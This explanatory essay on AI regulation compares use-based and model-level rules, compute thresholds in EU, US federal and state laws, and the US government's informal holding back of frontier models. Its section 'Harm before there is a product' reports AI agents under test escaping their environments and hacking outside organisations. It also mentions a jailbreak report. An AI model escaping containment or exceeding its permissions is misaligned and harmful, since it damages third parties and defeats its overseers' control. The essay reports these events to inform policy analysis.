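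The centre thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but otherwise not new. It also thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to put most defences where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, they recommended email scanners and lists of known malicious websites, which also work against human fraudsters. A government could go further and require hospitals or banks to install security updates promptly. Thousands of potential victims would bear the cost, though many of them should be doing this anyway.

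A model can greatly increase the damage from an existing kind of attack by making it cheaper. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and then earns $5,000, each attempt is worth $5 on average. The attack loses money if each attempt costs $20, but at $1 it is profitable to attack everyone. An estimate of marginal risk would miss this if it counted only the new kinds of attack a model makes possible.

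A rule for models might have required developers to test for hacking ability and withhold the parameters of any model that was too good at it. This could have prevented some of the attacks if it had come early enough and every developer of a comparable model had obeyed it. Both conditions are hard to meet, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, and a single foreign developer could supply the attackers. A company can also lose control of a model it never meant to publish, as happened with LLaMA, so the rule would have to cover security as well as release.

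The same rule would deprive defenders of a useful tool. People can use a model that finds software flaws to repair them as well as to exploit them, and Anderljung and colleagues allowed that defenders might gain more than attackers. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged the marginal risk of open models in finding software flaws to be low, but they wanted early warning of models able to carry out a complete attack, from studying the victim to hiding the traces. Their low estimate was for finding flaws, so it is weak evidence about the risk from a model that can carry out the whole attack.

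The resold access is easier to deal with because the company still runs the model. It can look for suspicious patterns across hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal far more than any single request, and suspend the account. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This duty applies whatever customers use the model for, so it belongs with the rules for models, even though it exists to catch bad uses.

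### Harm before there is a product

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked into outside organisations. There was no customer to regulate or intended purpose to classify. General law still applied. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a legal nonprofit's suit accusing OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and approval before sale, as Tutt proposed, would also have come too late because the agents were still being tested. Korzekwa's *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023) had complained that many proposals failed to confront what it takes to create powerful AI safely.

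The EU's AI Act might cover this kind of harm, because it requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Whether this requirement applies during testing depends on two exemptions in Article 2, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Paragraph 8 exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Paragraph 6 exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Legislators wanted to protect the freedom of science and avoid burdening research.

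Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) brought the dispute over these exemptions to public attention in October. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told the outlet that the act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

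The comparison gives a good reason to hold someone responsible, but it is a weak argument about the statute. The exemption ends when a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service, and an accident is neither in the usual sense. It would also be odd to call an unplanned escape "testing in real-world conditions", which suggests a deliberate trial.

The Commission gave a better argument to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. It said that providers of advanced models must manage risks, including loss of control, from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that this duty covers development before a model reaches the market, provided the act covers the model at all. So the argument is fairly strong for a model that the company later sells in Europe. But a safety rule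 should not depend on what happens to the model afterwards, and under this one, a company that deletes the model after the accident can say that the model never reached the market and the duty never existed.

Under the act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo therefore argues that a company may also come under the act when its staff start using a system for their work, even if it never sells the system. An agent that already writes the company's software would then have lost the testing exemption, and would qualify for the research exemption only if its sole purpose was scientific research. The argument is weaker for an agent that was only ever tested, because Apollo Research, which published Pistillo's memorandum, reads the act as excluding experiments and training that precede any deployment. A company whose staff use the agent only in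 California could also deny that this was use in the Union. And the act mentions putting *systems* into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, then sent both companies formal requests for information. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

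Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would be easier to defend than the claim that the escape put the agents on the market, because the Commission could accuse a company of neglecting a duty it already had, at least for a model the act covers.

The law on reporting such incidents is no clearer. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the act required about an earlier escape, in May. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models. A company could therefore dispute what it had to report, and regulators can hardly supervise tests that companies don't report.

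Compensation is also uncertain. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that under the EU's product liability rules a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asked whether a developer should be able to make that argument without showing what it had done to prevent the escape. The Commission had withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law.

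A clear duty to isolate test machines from outside networks could have prevented this harm. It would make some tests less realistic, since an agent may behave differently without the live internet, and it would slow the work a little. These drawbacks are modest for a company with a large security staff, but the same rule might seriously burden a university laboratory testing a harmless model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until its developer had dealt with the safety problems. He thought the power to restrict a model's access to the market was one of the act's strongest tools, but pointed out that a company could say it had shut one model down and was using another.

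Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about context still holds here, since the same agent would have been harmless on an isolated computer. But the context was the developer's own laboratory, so only a rule for developers could have changed it in time.

### Rivals or complements

Use-based rules work best when an identifiable organisation makes decisions about identifiable people, as employers, lenders and courts do. A regulator can find the organisation, the organisation can change its decision, and how the software works usually doesn't matter. Model-level rules are justified when regulators can't reach the person who would misuse the model, or when the harm occurs before anyone puts the model to use. These rules need to apply while the developer still controls the model. For fake videos and for hacking with models that are already public, both kinds of rule leave large gaps, and much of the protection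 has to come from platforms and better security.

For most harms, rules on models and rules on uses complement each other. Anderljung and colleagues said that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems, and that rules for frontier models should add to that work. Narayanan and Kapoor saw value in testing models but wanted outsiders to lead it, because a developer that discovers a dangerous ability it can't remove would prefer not to have looked. Cullen (2024) replied to their essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that choosing well takes skill.

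The two views conflict when a test finds that a model is very good at hacking and its developer wants to publish it. Narayanan and Kapoor would use the result mainly to strengthen defences, while Anderljung and colleagues would keep the model back until its developer could release it safely. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned a precedent that might narrow the difference. Security researchers who find a flaw in a product often keep it secret until the manufacturer has had time to repair it. A developer could likewise give its model to defenders first and publish it some months later, though this would help only if the defenders fixed most of the flaws it found before then.

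## Can a regulator identify the right developers and enforce rules on them?

Before 2023, opponents of licensing argued that nobody could define dangerous AI in a workable way and that the people building it were too scattered to inspect. Legislators in Europe and the United States have since written several definitions, most based on the computing power used to train a model and some also on the developer's size. None of the current laws requires developers of general models to get permission before training or releasing them. Yet in June 2026 the US government, without a licensing statute, got one company to withdraw its best models and another to delay a release.

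### Two proposals in the Senate

On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, IBM's chief privacy officer Christina Montgomery, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape, and independent experts would check the results.

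Montgomery repeated IBM's 2020 proposal to make the rules stricter for riskier uses. She thought existing agencies could do much of the work and that it was better not to delay them, though she agreed with one senator that the agencies lacked money and powers. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence, and could not understand how she could oppose a new agency. When he asked whether AI tools should need licences, she conceded that some potentially should.

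Senator Mazie Hirono objected to Montgomery's approach because the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she did not see how a rule about uses could separate the two. She also could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover everything AI does. Altman replied that he wanted licences for future systems approaching human-level general intelligence, not for the models of 2023.

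Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman what the law should cover. Altman said the easiest threshold would be an amount of training compute, which officials would have to adjust as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents, but thought it would be harder to write. Legislators mostly chose compute thresholds.

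### Lines based on computing power

A developer can estimate a language model's training compute before training starts. Each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, so a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens needs about

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

operations. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3 × 10^23 operations. In 2024 Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25, about 120 times as much.

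The same figure gives a rough cost. An Nvidia H100 chip might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million.

The EU's final AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless it succeeds, it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above this threshold.

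The act has lighter rules for other general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model can count as general-purpose from roughly 10^23 operations. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and give useful information to companies that build on the models. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. A vendor that builds a hiring tool on a commercial language model can now expect documents that the Commission's 2021 draft would not have required anyone to supply. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

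President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order called the models it covered "dual-use foundation models". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that this class overlaps with the EU's but is not the same. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. No publicly known model had crossed the 10^26 threshold when Biden signed the order. Llama 3.1, released later, was above the European threshold and below the American one. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rules for regular reporting.

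California's SB 1047 also set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but it added a second condition that training cost at least $100 million. At the prices above, a model just over the compute threshold would have met both conditions. If chips had then become 30% cheaper, the same training run would have cost about $98 million and the bill would no longer have covered it. As computing got cheaper, the cost condition would have protected smaller companies, but it would also have exempted equally capable models.

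Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system was deployed in a high-risk environment, used for critical decisions or used with sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

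The complaint about deployment fits a law on hiring or lending better than it fits SB 1047, which was meant to prevent mass casualties and very large damage. Someone planning an attack with a model will not register that use as a high-risk deployment. The warning about smaller models was stronger, and evidence for it soon appeared.

### Cheaper training and the trouble with counting

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at less than $6 million. V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 of March 2023 on many tests, although outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, six times as many.

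If the compute needed for a particular ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations at first will take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below all the main compute thresholds in these laws. Developers also keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time, including many that are no longer near the frontier.

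Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI began releasing it in the same month as Newsom's veto, along with a smaller version, o1-mini, that beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. They think o1-mini was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. Models like these do better when they have longer to think, so some of their ability comes from computing power that the company uses when answering a question, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count.

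This also weakens Whittlestone and Clark's idea that tracking compute would give governments early warning. Caputo (2025) expects serious consequences for compute-based rules if progress no longer comes mainly from larger pretraining runs.

Developers can also disagree about which computation to count. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations for its final training run, 3 × 10^25 for a branch it abandoned, and 2 × 10^25 for a "teacher" model whose answers it used as training data. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, just over the American threshold, but the final run alone is well below it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends including teacher models and discarded branches, because otherwise developers could hide much of their work from oversight. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect more such questions to arise, for instance if models keep learning after release.

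Officials can try to keep the threshold up to date. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend its thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve, while California's newer law requires only an annual reassessment. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. The European threshold is therefore easier to correct than SB 1047's would have been in its first years, provided the Commission notices such a model in time.

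The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal testing centre define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities. Altman preferred this approach in 2023, and it would be closer to what legislators care about. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI gave a similar warning about the EU's draft in 2022. A legislature could avoid most of this problem by using compute or company size to decide who has to run the tests, and the results to decide what happens next.

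### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would select companies by their research spending, and they estimate that only five to ten American firms develop models at the frontier. These firms change much more slowly than their models. A rule for companies can also cover dangers that do not come from any single model. For example, a spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a hundred small models working together might do what none could do alone.

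Their approach would also remove the need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The company would report regularly on any major new abilities it had found and how it had tested for them. It would make an extra report before any decision likely to increase the danger substantially, whether it called that decision a new release or an update.

A company might try to avoid regulation by splitting its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, evasion would be obvious. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous abilities that spread to smaller developers. Their sample clause also counts only research aimed at broadly capable models with something like human reasoning, so lawyers could still argue about the technology.

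California combined the two approaches in SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same revenue figure. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also focuses on large frontier developers.

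Four invented companies show how differently these lines work:

- One has $10 billion in revenue, spends $5 billion a year on AI research and sells a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Every line covers it.
- A laboratory with no revenue spends $2 billion of its investors' money in a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers it fully, but in California it has only the lighter duties.
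- A company with $100 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget sells a model in Europe that took 3 × 10^25 operations. Only the EU's line covers it.
- A small developer publishes a cheap model that took 3 × 10^24 operations. It is below all the lines, though it might owe the EU's lighter duties, and the Commission could designate the model if it proved capable enough.

California's revenue test spares start-ups paperwork, but revenue doesn't reliably show how dangerous a developer's model is. The laboratory in the second example might have the most dangerous model of the four. The fourth company is a problem for all of these laws, because a rule for the largest developers may never cover the makers of the cheap open models that attackers were using in autumn 2026.

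### Disclosure, audit and permission

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers.

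New York will give developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers. Registration helps officials find the companies, but it would be licensing only if officials could stop a company from operating by refusing to register it.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of the three state laws. Illinois's law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit, unlike a published framework, can reveal that a company is not doing what it promised, but it doesn't let the state block the company's next model.

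| Measure | Who falls under it | Main duties | Permission needed? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Models presumed risky above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | No | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10^26 operations | Report plans, security and test results | No | Revoked January 2025 |
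| California SB 1047 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety plan, audits, reasonable care | No | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties above $500 million revenue | Publish framework and reports, report incidents | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers above $500 million revenue | Publish framework, report incidents, register | No | Takes effect January 2027 |
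| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Publish framework, report incidents, annual audits | No | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 |

California and New York both gave up stronger rules to get their laws passed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry and traded away provisions on safety and liability. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have made the first judgment about the risk themselves instead of applying for a licence, but the state could have sued them for getting it wrong. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

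The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. This is a fair criticism of the American laws. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. The EU does require providers to reduce systemic risks, though the Commission has not yet shown how much it will require them to reduce those risks.

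The penalties differ even more than the duties. For a company with $10 billion in annual worldwide revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3%, or $300 million. A large American developer probably has more to fear from bad publicity than from California's fine.

### Holding models back without a licensing law

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It required security agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and gave the director of the National Security Agency the power to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could ask whether an unreleased model was covered. They could then give the government access for up to 30 days before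 sharing the model with other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order had the sort of capability threshold that Altman had wanted, but the threshold was secret. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy describes a system in which a developer approaches the government to find out whether its model is covered.

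Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had strong hacking abilities. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone and restored them only on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the controls apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's refusals. It calls the decision arbitrary because it relied on no formal testing or agreed threshold and came after customers had started using the model.

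On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly cleared a wider release on 8 July.

In October Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the result a "de facto" licensing system (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writing for Lawfare). He had argued in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step amounted to licensing, but the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only. Conner is a political opponent of the administration, but Dean Ball, who worked in Trump's White House science office, reached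 a similar conclusion in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of separate interventions without clear rules.

"De facto licensing" is a reasonable name for this. No published rule forbade OpenAI to release GPT-5.6, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best models for nineteen days, which gave it a strong reason to wait for approval. The government's best defence is that the hacking danger was new and it could not wait for Congress to act. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

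The legal basis was weak. Just Security argued that the administration could not have created mandatory licensing without a statute and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. However, a court can do little about a request that a company accepts. American export controls can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but a chatbot's user receives answers, not the model. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the Commerce Department has said that potential access to outputs that do not exist yet is not a release. In May 2025, the department had also rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created an export category for model parameters.

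These events disprove part of the old objection to licensing. Officials had no trouble finding the developers, and they could quickly cut off public access to a model, though only because Anthropic ran it on computers it controlled. The objection that developers must know in advance whether they need permission is still a good one. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August, but The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Conner could not say which models the framework covered or whether a developer could still share a model with foreign governments.

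Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines a government accepting one political party's committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the other's. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

Congress has considered at least two broader plans. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty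 of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Unlike a licence requirement, a power to block would let a developer go ahead unless the government objected. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026.

### What enforcement has tested so far

No regulator has yet had to prove in public that a developer crossed a compute threshold it claimed to be under. The companies that matter most are well known and far above the thresholds, so hard cases have not come up. Checking what these companies do has been more difficult. The European Commission knew that OpenAI was a covered developer but still did not get a report on the escape in May 2026.

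California has had SB 53 for a little less than a year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the state's choices about how to implement the law as still open and as likely to affect other governments. New York and Illinois have not started enforcing their laws. In Europe, the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August, and it could still lose the argument over whether the AI Act covers testing inside a laboratory.

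It is too early to know whether these laws have made AI safer. The disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. If one would happen every 20 years on average without a law, any single year would have a 95% chance of passing without a disaster, so California's first year under SB 53 would probably have looked the same even if the law did nothing. Smaller events would be more useful evidence, such as a developer delaying a release after a bad test or an auditor finding that a company had ignored its own framework. Illinois's audits may produce some of this evidence from 2028.

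The American interventions are no easier to judge. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the administration as regularly blocking releases on unspecified criteria. The government has not published its hacking test or Fable 5's results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model was more dangerous than others on sale, whether Anthropic fixed anything before it returned, or whether its nineteen-day absence prevented any attacks.
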